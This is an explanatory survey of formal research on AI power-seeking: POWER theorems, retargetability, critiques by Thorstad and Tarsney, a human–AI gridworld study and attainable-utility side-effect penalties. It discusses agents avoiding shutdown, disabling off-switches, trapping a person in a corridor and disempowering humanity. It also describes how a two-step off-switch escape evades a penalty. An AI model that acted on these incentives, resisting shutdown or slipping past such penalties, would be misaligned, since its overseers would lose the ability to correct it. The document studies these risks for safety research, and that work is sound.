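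The three-room example gives the same numbers if the left-hand door leads instead to a gallery, which has one door to A and another to the hall. An agent in the gallery can still reach all three rooms, so the gallery's POWER approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1, while the hall's is 2/3. But an agent that wants B or C gets there sooner by going straight to the hall, so only the agents that want A, a third of the total, enter the gallery. POWER averages over the goals an agent might have, but an agent with a particular goal gains nothing from access to rooms it does not want.

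The results for power and for optimal action agree at a fork, where each action rules out the options the other offers. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. When the theorems' conditions don't hold, the distribution of rewards can determine whether most agents seek power. In another of the blog post's examples, one path leads to a dead end and the other leads to a further choice. When rewards are skewed towards high values, about 91% of agents take the dead end at a particular discount factor.

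### Agents that do not maximise reward

These results concern agents with optimal policies, which trained systems rarely have in complicated environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It considers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and selects an outcome, possibly at random. Such a procedure is retargetable from a set X of outcomes to a set Y if some exchange turns every parameter for which it favours X into one for which it favours Y. If n different exchanges do this, and no two produce the same parameter, then in every orbit at least n times as many parameters lead the procedure to favour Y as lead it to favour X. In the three rooms, X contains only A, Y contains B and C, and n is 2. With 99 rooms beyond the hall, n would be 99.

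Some odd procedures meet this condition. The perfect minimiser from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument chooses the worst room, so it also goes right in four of the six arrangements. An agent that ignores its rewards and picks a final room at random ends up in B or C two times out of three. An agent that always goes left does not meet the condition, and neither does the agent that cannot open the right-hand door. Repairing that door raises the number of arrangements in which the agent goes right from zero to four, without changing its goal in any of them.

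Turner and Tadepalli find the same pattern in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game about exploring a temple and collecting items. DQN, a training method from 2015, cannot produce an agent that leaves the first room, whatever rewards are chosen. They then imagine a method that can explore three more rooms, with a reward for each item the agent holds at the end. An agent that stays in the first room can get a key, and one that leaves can also get a sword. If the rewards make the agent stay, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping the two values makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that under most reward settings, advanced ones will produce agents that seek power in the real world.

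The tendency depends on whether the agent is rewarded for outcomes or for actions. At the start of the game, the agent has five possible moves. Suppose only "down" keeps it alive. If its reward depends on what it will eventually see on the screen, it tends to choose "down", because survival leads to many more screens. If its reward depends only on which button it presses, it tends to choose one of the other four and die. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, and less useful in practice.

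Their theorem thus replaces the assumption of optimality with a condition that must be verified for each training method. They verify it for simple procedures and argue for it less formally in the video game. They do not see how to apply the result to partially observable environments with infinitely many states, which may include much of the real world.

### Agents whose goals come from training

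An orbit includes reward functions that an agent's training would have ruled out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, which they call the training-compatible goal set. They assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of these goals, and prove that it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can either accept or avoid it.

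The three rooms show why training may make so little difference. Suppose an agent trained only in the hall learned to enter C rather than B. Three of the six arrangements give C a higher reward than B. The agent is now put at the start, and A is the shutdown state, on which its training had no bearing. A has the highest reward in one of those three arrangements and C has it in the other two, so the agent avoids shutdown in two cases out of three, the same proportion as before training.

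The assumption that compatible goals are equally likely is hard to defend. In CoinRun, many goals were compatible with training, but the agents generally ran to the end of the level. One critic objected that language models do not fit the idea of a network selecting a goal from such a set. The reply was that a system might instead acquire motivations tied to whatever accompanied reward in training, and that these would still lead to some power-seeking, because gaining power accompanies many kinds of reward. This reply is plausible, but it relies on an expectation about training rather than on the theorem.

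### How much a move towards power reveals

If agents with many different goals make the same move, the move says little about which goal an agent has. As an illustration, suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that training gave an agent the intended favourite, room C, and that it gave the agent a favourite room at random. The agent is far-sighted and able to open both doors. With the intended goal, it is certain to go right. With a random favourite, it goes right two times out of three. After seeing it go right, the observer should put the probability of the intended goal at

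0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3) = 0.6.

An agent with a random favourite enters C only one time in three. If the observer had seen only that the agent ended up in C, the probability would be

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75.

If there were 99 rooms beyond the hall, including C, going right would raise the probability from 0.5 to only 0.503, while entering C would raise it to 0.99. When a position offers more options, an agent reveals less about its objective by moving there and more by its eventual choice.

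An agent that avoids shutdown may likewise have almost any goal, including the intended one. Turner and Tadepalli mention a robot cartographer whose owners would want it to protect itself from deactivation. Avoiding shutdown is therefore weak evidence of misalignment, although it may still be dangerous if the goal is wrong.

These figures assume that an unintended favourite is equally likely to be any of the rooms. If training that went wrong produced a preference for A nine times out of ten, moving right would be strong evidence of the intended goal, raising its probability to 0.91.

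### Counting arrangements is not predicting goals

Turner and colleagues count every reward function in an orbit equally. They acknowledge that some are more likely to be specified than others, because designers try to specify good ones, but answer that it may still be hard to find reward functions in the orbit that do not reward harmful power-seeking.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticised the power-seeking theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show* and developed the criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If he could also commit blackmail, valued at −150, or murder, valued at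 −500, a crime would have the highest value in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements, but the longer list of crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

The objection is right about probability. Suppose room A is the shutdown state and nine in ten of the agents that training produces favour A. Those agents go left, even though going right is still the better choice under four of the six arrangements. An observer can use the count of arrangements to predict what agents will do only if they have no reason to think one arrangement more likely than another, and anyone who knows how a system was trained has some reason to think so.

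Defenders of the theorems can reply that training determines less about an agent's choices than Thorstad's example suggests. The man's upbringing covered robbery, but an AI system may face choices unlike any in its training, and Krakovna and Kramar's result is about those choices. However, the unintended goal learned in CoinRun closely resembled the intended one, and a random exchange of rewards would be unlikely to produce it. Predicting whether a trained agent will seek power would require knowing which unintended goals its training tends to produce in place of the intended one, and how many of those favour power.

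### From keeping options open to disempowering people

Thorstad mainly objects that people use the theorems to support a much stronger claim than they establish. He separates three claims: that power might help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that agents with a wide range of goals might pursue power, and that they might pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. An argument for catastrophe depends on the third. Money, for example, would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

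The shutdown result would help explain why people could not easily stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it does not establish that an agent would try. An agent that improves its ability to achieve its goals has more power in the sense of the theorems, even if its goal is to save whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they say they do not yet understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

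Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, helps explain when seeking power means disempowering others. In his example, a group of friends is ordering a pizza, and each would give way if anyone else asked for a different topping. Each friend has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. But when agents want different things and refuse to defer, one can get its way only if the others cannot prevent it, so seeking power means disempowering others to some extent. Whether an AI system would be in this position depends on its goals and its willingness to defer, which the theorems do not specify.

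Thorstad also doubts that future systems will be misaligned enough to pursue such a course. He asked GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Turner (2022) had already answered this kind of argument in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, noting that a system may know what people want without acting on it. The refusal is better evidence that the model understands the moral question than of what it would do if it had power.

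Another of Thorstad's objections uses the counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which an agent can only count sheep. An agent that enters can never leave, but it can move freely between the states inside. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, and most reward functions favour going in. In the example of the three rooms, dividing A into ten cells would put ten of the twelve final states on the left, so going right would be best for only a sixth of reward functions.

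If the theorems describe how agents will behave, engineers can make agents safe by building a Dreamland, a large set of states in which the agent only counts sheep. But sophisticated agents might see all these states as much the same, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to what they will do.

Turner's reply to the critic who imagined a log of every button press suggests a defense of the shutdown result. Agents whose goals concern the outside world still treat Dreamland as one outcome, because they give the same reward to every cell in it. But the result then depends on an assumption about what agents care about, whereas it had seemed to depend on the number of states.

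Tarsney's argument for survival does not depend on counting states. An agent that has shut down can do nothing more, while one that stays on can either sit idle, which leads to much the same future, or do something else. Staying on is therefore at least as good for any goal, however large the shutdown area is. The argument treats being switched off and sitting idle as equivalent, which Tarsney admits is an idealisation. It fails for an agent that values being off or obeying the person who told it to shut down.

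### Positions that power alone cannot rank

Tarsney considers the theorems from reinforcement learning too dependent on particular environments and on a particular kind of goal, a discounted sum of rewards. He works instead with decision trees, in which an agent makes choices and meets chance events until it reaches a final outcome. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, and a position gives an agent more power if it makes a wider range of lotteries available. The agent maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of preferences, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. Tarsney proves a result for each of four ways one position can offer more than another.

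| What the more powerful position offers | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | More likely to choose it than the other |
| Every lottery the other offers, with some freedom to shift each one in any direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | At least as likely to choose it as the other |
| A relabelled copy, with some freedom to shift each lottery in any direction | More likely to choose it than the other |

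Ignoring delays, an agent at the start can reach everything it could reach from the hall, and also room A. The hall offers a relabelled copy of what A offers, because swapping A and B turns the certainty of A into the certainty of B. An example of the second row is a free choice of rooms compared with a machine that picks a room at random, with some chance of picking each of the three. Every agent that prefers some rooms to others wants the free choice, and would accept some small risk to get it.

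Many pairs of positions do not fit any row. Suppose one position lets the agent veto a room, and each of the other two then comes up with probability 1/2. Another position lets the agent favour a room, which then comes up with probability 3/5, while each of the others has probability 1/5. The table below gives the expected utility of each position for three agents.

| Utilities of the three rooms | Veto a room | Favour a room |
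|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.7 | 0.68 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to rule out the one bad room, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good room. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that any ranking that covers every pair of positions will wrongly predict what random agents choose under some distribution of goals that his conditions allow.

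When rewards are uniformly distributed, POWER is higher for the veto (0.625) than for favouring a room (0.6). But this order depends on the uniform distribution and would reverse if most agents were hard to please. If an observer does not know what the agents want, the calculated POWER does not help with such a choice.

Power-seeking is easier to predict when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because easy and hard agents both want it. Suppose an agent values three rooms at 1, 0.4 and 0 and faces a draw that gives each room an equal chance, for an expected utility of 0.47. It can instead try to seize control of the draw, which gets it the best room if it succeeds and the worst if it fails. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below 53%. If the same agent already had a guaranteed outcome worth 0.9,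 it would accept a chance of failure of no more than 10%.

Tarsney accordingly expects power to predict little about the behavior of AI agents in a world with many strong competitors, where nobody can hope for complete control and trying for it has serious downsides. Power would predict more about a system capable enough to have a good chance of success. Even then, the prediction could fail if the agent was averse to seeking power in itself, or if its prospects were already good. He notes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, though he does not argue that the goals of real systems will be close to random.

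### Turner's change of mind

In his 2022 dissertation, Turner concluded from the theorems that most goals conflict with human goals and that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction. He also predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent system a reason to take over the world.

In May 2023 he added a note to the top of his early blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that the post treats the reward function as the thing the agent wants. In training, reward is a signal that changes a network's behaviour, and any resulting goals may have little to do with the formula that produced the signal. So although most reward functions favour the hall, most trained agents may not.

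The note does not challenge the proofs, and it refers readers to the work on retargetability for a more realistic treatment of reward. In the retargetability theorem, the reward function can be a setting that engineers change, and a trained agent need not want reward. The theorem requires that swapping the rewards in training reliably swaps the outcomes that the trained agents bring about. Turner and Tadepalli expect this to hold for capable real-world agents, but they label that expectation speculation. Researchers could test it by training the same system many times with rearranged rewards and recording the outcomes.

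## Exact calculations with a human and an AI in small grid environments

The theorems about power-seeking concern a single agent in a fixed environment, and leave open what happens to a person's power when an AI system in the same environment gains options. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied this question in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of square cells where an agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. These worlds are small enough for a computer to work out the best policy for any reward function, so the results do not depend on how well an agent was trained.

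The study began with one agent in a maze. Harris found that a very short-sighted agent had about the same POWER at every junction, because only the next step mattered to it. A far-sighted agent had the most POWER in a few cells near the middle, from which it could reach every part of the maze quickly. If many far-sighted agents value the same few cells, they might compete for them, but a calculation with one agent can't show that.

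### The person learns first and the AI second

POWER is hard to define for two agents because the best policy for each depends on what the other does. One could look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies such that neither agent can do better by changing only its own. But an environment may have several equilibria with different values, and POWER would then have no definite value. Stavrianos and Turner had earlier studied POWER in Bayesian games, where players are uncertain about each other's goals. For reinforcement learning, Harris and his co-author avoid the problem by fixing the order in which the agents learn:

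1. Sample a pair of reward functions, one for the person and one for the AI.
2. Calculate the person's optimal policy while the AI moves at random. This represents a person alone in nature, before anyone has built the AI.
3. Freeze the person's policy.
4. Calculate the AI's optimal policy against the frozen one.
5. Let both agents follow their policies, and calculate how much reward each collects from every starting state.

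They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and average the results. A state here is a joint state, which records the positions of both agents, and each agent's reward for each joint state is an independent draw from between 0 and 1. Writing V_H and V_A for the discounted rewards that the person and the AI collect under these policies, the two definitions are

POWER_H(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V_H(s) − R_H(s)],

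POWER_A(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V_A(s) − R_A(s)].

In their summary of the method, Harris and simonsdsuo subtract the AI's reward, R_A, in both the AI's formula and the person's. This looks like a slip in the person's formula, since their technical appendix subtracts R_H there. It doesn't affect the results, because both rewards average 1/2 in every state.

The fixed order represents the assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that people would seem not to change. It also gives the AI a large advantage, because the AI knows exactly what the person will do in every situation, while the person follows a policy that was optimal only when the AI moved at random. POWER_H is therefore the POWER of a non-optimal agent, and it reflects this handicap as well as any conflict between the two agents' goals.

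### Two correlations

The study measures agreement on goals by β, the correlation between the two agents' rewards. It is 1 if the agents always have the same reward function and 0 if their reward functions are independent. Agreement on instrumental goals is α, the correlation between the agents' POWER across all joint states. (This β has nothing to do with the β that measured how reliably an agent chooses.)

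Because α uses joint states, it can reflect rivalry over a position. If each agent wants the centre of the grid to itself, the state with the person in the centre and the AI in a corner has high POWER for the person and low POWER for the AI, which lowers α. But α is an average over all joint states and may hide local conflicts. Two friends playing Minecraft may benefit from most of the same situations, and so have a positive α, although only one of them can mine a given block of gold.

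Harris and his co-author acknowledge a more serious problem with β. Two reward functions can be highly correlated even though the AI's favourite state is one of the worst for the person. Suppose the AI's reward equals the person's, except that it is 1 whenever the person's is below 0.01. The correlation is 0.94, but in a world with 81 states there is a 56% chance that the person's reward is below 0.01 in at least one of them, and the AI's favourite state is then worth almost nothing to the person. They consider correlation good enough for their small examples but useless as a measure of alignment in practice. The distances between reward functions described earlier suit that purpose better.

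### When the AI's options help the person and when they do not

On a 3 by 3 grid, each agent can be in any of nine cells, which gives 81 joint states. In the first set of calculations, the agents had identical reward functions, so β was 1. Because they received the same reward at every step, they had the same POWER in every joint state, and α was also 1.

When the person was in the centre, they had more POWER with the AI also in the centre than with it in a corner. The AI's position mattered slightly more than the person's. The person's POWER was 0.9206 with the AI in the centre and the person in a corner, and 0.9139 with the positions reversed. An AI with the person's reward function uses its options to benefit the person, and uses them better than the person would.

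In the second set, the agents' reward functions were independent, so β was 0. The person now had more POWER when the AI was in a corner than when it was in the centre. The AI's POWER depended on its own position and hardly on the person's. The correlation α was about −0.5. Harris and his co-author call the combination of unrelated goals and a negative α "instrumental misalignment by default", and conclude that agents with unrelated goals will tend to compete.

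The agents on this grid could pass through each other and could not block each other's path, so it is not obvious why giving the AI options should leave the person worse off. A smaller example helps show why. Suppose a person is in the hall of the three-room building and can enter B or C. An AI in a separate wing is either locked in one cell or free to choose between two. Both move once, at the same time, then stay put. As on the grid, each combination of room and cell has its own random reward for each agent. The person expects the AI to move at random, so they pick the room with the higher average reward over the AI's possible cells. The AI knows which room that will be and picks the cell it prefers. The table also includes the case in which the AI's reward is always 1 minus the person's.

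| AI's reward function | Person's POWER, AI locked in | Person's POWER, AI free | AI's POWER, locked in | AI's POWER, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the person's | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Independent | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Opposite | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

When the rewards are independent, freeing the AI lowers the person's POWER from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the AI has nothing to gain from harming the person. The person cares which cell the AI is in, but the AI chooses for unrelated reasons. Its choice is effectively random to the person, who can therefore choose only between two averages. If we also include the cases where the person is locked in a room, α is −0.17 across the four combinations.

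This loss depends on two assumptions. The first is that the person's reward varies with the AI's position. If each agent cared only about its own position, freeing the AI would leave the person's POWER at 0.67, and α would be exactly 0. The same holds for any grid on which the agents can pass through each other, because each agent's POWER would then depend only on its own position. Instrumental misalignment by default on the 3 by 3 grid therefore results from drawing a new reward for every joint state. Harris and his co-author mention in a footnote that, under this assumption, each agent's moves change the rewards available to the other. People do care about what others around them are doing, but seldom so much that a neighbour's single step changes the value of all their nearby options.

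The second assumption is that the person cannot respond to the AI. If the person could see which cell the AI had entered before choosing a room, they would again get the better of two rewards and their POWER would return to 0.67, so the inability to adapt is enough to explain the whole loss in this example.

### How much agreement the person needs

Harris and his co-author also looked for the lowest β at which α is no longer negative. They sampled an identical pair of reward functions with probability β and an independent pair otherwise. POWER is an average over pairs, so each agent's POWER in each state is then

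β × (POWER with identical rewards) + (1 − β) × (POWER with independent rewards).

On the 3 by 3 grid, α rose smoothly from about −0.5 to 1 as β rose from 0 to 1, crossing zero at a β of about 0.2. The researchers take this as a sign that the person has to make a real effort to align the AI just to avoid conflict.

In this calculation, a β of 0.2 means a one-in-five chance that the AI has exactly the person's goal and a four-in-five chance that it has an unrelated one, not that its goal somewhat resembles the person's. Harris and his co-author caution that the curve depends strongly on this way of mixing the two cases. The threshold also varies between environments, and in the example of the hall and the two cells, α reaches zero when β is about 0.09. The 0.2 threshold is therefore poor evidence of how hard it would be to align a real system.

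### A maze in which the agents can block each other

The larger environment is a maze with 31 open cells, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. Harris and simonsdsuo ran it with independent rewards throughout. They then added a rule that the two agents cannot occupy the same cell, which leaves 31 × 30 = 930 joint states and lets one agent block the other. The table gives α for each case.

| Discount factor of both agents | Agents may overlap | Agents may not overlap |
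|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four values are negative, but the rule against overlapping has opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents.

With γ at 0.1 and overlapping allowed, the person's POWER was 0.680 when the AI was in a neighbouring corridor cell and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction, where it had more options. The new rule against overlapping reversed this order, because a neighbouring AI now blocked one of the person's moves. The person's POWER was then 0.640 with the AI in the neighbouring cell and 0.651 with the AI at the junction. The AI also had less POWER when the two were side by side. This shared interest in staying apart made α less negative.

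With γ at 0.99, blocking the human was useful to the AI. The maze has a dead-end corridor in the upper right, and an agent standing at its entrance can keep the other from leaving. The human's POWER was much lower in the corridor's two vulnerable cells when the AI was close enough to shut them in. The AI's POWER was highest in these same joint states.

The AI probably benefits because its reward, like the person's, depends on both positions. By confining the person, it gains control over which joint states occur. An AI whose reward depended only on its own position would have less reason to trap anyone. Real systems could have other reasons to confine people that this environment does not include, such as preventing interference with a task.

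High POWER in these states also does not mean that the AI usually traps the person. To do so, it has to stay at the mouth of the corridor and give up its own freedom to move. In reply to a reader, Harris explained that the AI has more POWER when it keeps its options open than when it is blocking the corridor. Being able to block raises its POWER because its reward function might make blocking worthwhile. The study does not report how often blocking is worthwhile.

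Harris and his co-author tried different discount factors and noticed that signs of the blocking option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9. Below that point, positions from which the AI could block the corridor did not visibly raise its POWER. The researchers describe the observation as anecdotal and did not publish the data. If it holds up, tests limited to agents with γ of 0.9 or below would show no sign that the AI could benefit from confining the person, even with the same maze and distribution of goals.

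### Could a change in a person's POWER reveal alignment?

These results suggest a test of alignment that works even when two agents behave differently. In the table for the hall and the two cells, the agents are in different parts of the building and make different kinds of choices, so comparing their moves would reveal nothing. But freeing the AI raises the person's POWER if the two have the same rewards and lowers it if their rewards are independent or opposite. One could give an AI more options, calculate whether people's POWER rose or fell, and treat the result as evidence about the AI's goals.

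POWER and the two correlations are averages over many pairs of goals, which makes them hard to apply to a developer's one AI with one goal. In the calculations with identical rewards, the AI's goal changes whenever the person's does, but an AI that happens to share a person's present goal may keep that goal when the person's changes. Suppose a far-sighted person at the start of the three-room building wants to go to C, and a robot carries everyone it meets to C. This person gets exactly what they want, but their POWER falls from about 3/4 to 1/2 because the robot would take them to C whatever they wanted. The test would therefore count the robot as misaligned.

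It can also be a mistake to conclude from a rise in a person's POWER that a robot shares their goal. If the right-hand door is jammed, a far-sighted person at the start has a POWER of 1/2. A robot that forces the door open for its own purposes raises this to about 3/4. The person can do more for now, but the robot's goal may have nothing to do with theirs, and it may later shut them in.

The calculations also assume that the AI has full information. One reader described two agents that want to build the same house but cannot see into each other's minds. Each might reason that it must survive to make sure the house is built properly, and so start protecting itself and gathering resources, until the two fight despite having identical goals. Harris replied that the model is not very informative about such cases, because the AI knows the person's policy and the person never considers the AI.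 With identical rewards, α is therefore 1 by construction, which is not evidence that agents with the same goal would cooperate in practice. He similarly said that the model can represent a chess game between a person and a vastly superior AI, but not one between two roughly equal players.

The evidence is also narrow. Harris and his co-author ran hundreds of experiments but describe only a handful, which they call anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation. They used only uniform rewards, although they note that real-world rewards are sparser and often very unequal. In early tests, the policy they assigned to the AI while the person was learning affected the results fairly strongly. A person who had learned alongside an AI with a fixed, predictable policy tended to do worse later than one who had learned alongside an AI that moved at random. Gladstone AI, where the study was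 done, has released its software as an open-source package called POWERplay, so other researchers can check whether α stays negative under different assumptions. A natural first test would give each agent a reward that depends mostly on its own position and only slightly on the other agent's.

### Non-obstruction

Turner proposed a related criterion that applies to a single AI with a fixed policy. He imagines a person who can either turn the AI on or leave it off, and who might have any goal P from some set S. The function pol, which also appears in the definition of POWER for non-optimal agents, gives the policy this person would follow for each goal. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if, for every goal P in S,

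V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off),

where V_P is the payoff the person can expect when they pursue P by following pol(P). In other words, whichever of these goals the person has, turning the AI on does not leave them worse off.

The robot that carries everyone to C obstructs the goals of reaching A and B, but not the goal of reaching C. Turner gives a similar example of an AI that takes control of the world and enforces the values people held when they built it. This AI is aligned with one goal and obstructs most others. He wants more than alignment with one goal because people do not know exactly what their goals are and might later discover that they had specified the wrong one. If an AI is non-obstructive over a wide set of goals, such a mistake leaves people no worse off than they would have been without the AI.

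An AI that is non-obstructive for every goal in S cannot lower the person's average success over those goals, however one weights them. But an AI can raise the average and still obstruct some of the goals. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of achieving each of three goals without the AI. With the AI on, they are certain to achieve the first two and have no chance of achieving the third. Their average chance rises from 60% to 67%, so the AI counts as an improvement when judged by the average. It still fails the test of non-obstruction, provided that S includes the third goal.

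The choice of S matters because no AI can satisfy the criterion for every possible goal. For example, turning on any AI obstructs the goal of never turning one on. People would also want an AI to obstruct some goals, such as torture. The result also depends on what would have happened with the AI off. If a hostile AI were about to kill everyone anyway, an AI that killed everyone first would count as non-obstructive. And since the criterion concerns actual consequences, a friendly AI would count as obstructive if switching it on unforeseeably caused a disaster.

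Non-obstruction does not separate an AI's objective from its capability either. Turner points out that an AI devoted to making paperclips would hardly obstruct people far more intelligent than it, but with the same goal it would become obstructive if it grew more capable and they did not. Non-obstruction is therefore a reasonable criterion for whether an AI is safe to turn on at its present level of ability, but poor evidence about its objective, because a weak AI may pass the test due to its weakness.

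One critic objected that the definition depends mostly on pol, which requires knowing how a person would act under each goal they might have had. Turner agrees that nobody can write down this function and offers non-obstruction as a way of thinking about the problem, not as a method for building safe systems. The gridworld calculations avoid this difficulty only by assuming that the person plans perfectly for a world without AI.

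Because nobody can verify non-obstruction over a wide range of goals, Turner suggests aiming for corrigibility, which he defines as the AI letting people correct it without manipulating them. People who can correct an AI can usually stop it from obstructing them, unless it acts too fast for them to respond. Carey and Everitt (2023) formally connect the two ideas in *Human Control*. In their analysis, a vigilant user calls for a shutdown when the system would otherwise do harm. They prove that a system keeps the user vigilant and obeys an instruction to shut down if it remains non-obstructive under every change to the user's behaviour and interests that preserves vigilance.

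## Training experiments that limit an agent's power or protect a person's

A developer can estimate how much power an agent or a person has and include that estimate in the reward during training, even though nobody can check whether the agent would obstruct any of the goals a person might turn out to have. Some researchers have used such estimates to restrain the agent, and others to make it increase what people can do. Both approaches are attractive when nobody can verify the agent's objective, because neither requires the developer to know which objective is right.

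### Penalising changes in what an agent can attain

Engineers can correct a reward function once they notice it is wrong, but the agent may already have done irreversible damage. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP) to limit such damage. In their example, the designers of a factory robot will probably want the floor clean and the machines intact, whatever they eventually decide the robot should do. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals is therefore likely to keep its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it yet.

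The designer picks a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. The agent then receives its ordinary reward R minus a penalty:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅).

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary reward function i if it took action a in state s and then acted optimally for i, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The numerator adds up how much the action changes the reward the agent could collect under each auxiliary function. Dividing by the denominator makes the scale of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

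Suppose the agent at the start of the three-room building can also wait, γ is 0.9, and there are three auxiliary reward functions, each giving 1 per step in one room and 0 elsewhere.

| Move at the start | Value for goal A | Value for goal B | Value for goal C | Total change from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8.10 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 0 |
| Left | 9.00 | 0 | 0 | 15.48 |
| Right | 0 | 8.10 | 8.10 | 9.72 |

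The values for waiting sum to 22.68, so the penalty is 0.68λ for going left and 0.43λ for going right. Entering C from the hall adds a penalty of 0.56λ. When λ is 1, an agent with a reward of 1 for C and 0.4 for A still goes right and into C, and its discounted total falls from 8.1 to about 7.2. If λ is above about 8.7, the agent stays at the start forever.

The agent incurs part of the penalty for going right because the hall is closer to B and C than the start is, and the formula penalizes gains as well as losses. Unlike a penalty on the change in POWER, this formula does not let gains for some goals cancel losses for others.

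Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, because an agent about to be shut down would improve its prospects for almost every such goal by avoiding shutdown. If the penalty covered only losses, the agent could escape correction without being penalized.

The formula can still miss an escape that takes more than one step. Suppose an agent shuts down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward function gives 1 for every step it stays on. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch at once has a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Turner and colleagues put the value of waiting at γ/(1 − γ) = 249, because an agent that has waited can still disable the switch on the second step. The unscaled penalty is then only 1. But this agent would never be off, so the penalty should be 0 and the problem is slightly worse than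 they state. To fix it, they compare the two choices after several more steps of inaction. The agent that disabled the switch is then still on and the agent that waited is off, so the difference is large.

The researchers tested AUP in five small gridworlds with 30 random auxiliary reward functions. In each gridworld, the agent could earn a reward of 1 for its task, and the researchers deducted 2 from a score hidden from the agent if it caused a particular side effect. The full method got the best possible result in all five. The table shows where an agent without a penalty, several weaker versions of AUP, and an earlier method called relative reachability failed. Relative reachability penalises an agent only for reducing its ability to reach states.

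| Side effect to avoid | What failed |
|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | No penalty |
| Bumping into a person walking past | No penalty |
| Disabling the off-switch | No penalty; comparison after one step only; comparison with the starting state; penalty on losses only; relative reachability |
| Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | Comparison with a world in which the agent never acted; relative reachability |
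| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Comparison with the starting state |

The vase example shows how a penalty can create a bad incentive. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken. When the penalty applies to every difference from that outcome, the agent keeps incurring it as long as the vase is whole, so it collects its reward for rescuing the vase and then puts it back on the belt.

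The off-switch test was less demanding than it may look. The agent could not reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best possible result was an agent that left both the goal and the switch alone. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used their method of comparison. The random goals therefore do not explain the success in these environments, although as few as five of them were enough to prevent side effects.

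### A larger environment

The gridworlds had dozens of states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved to SafeLife, a test suite with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. Its reward ignored the green patterns nearby, and the researchers measured side effects by how much those patterns ended up differing from what they would have been without the agent.

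The penalty was the average change over the auxiliary reward functions, without the scaling, and the main tests used only one such function. To create it, the researchers let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress each view of the grid into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to obtain this reward and the last 3.9 million learning its task under the penalty. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

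| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Surprisingly, a single arbitrary auxiliary function could protect patterns nobody had mentioned. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve at once, so the damage can be detected using almost any one of them. They were also surprised by the results with four and eight auxiliary functions, because in the gridworlds more functions had meant fewer side effects.

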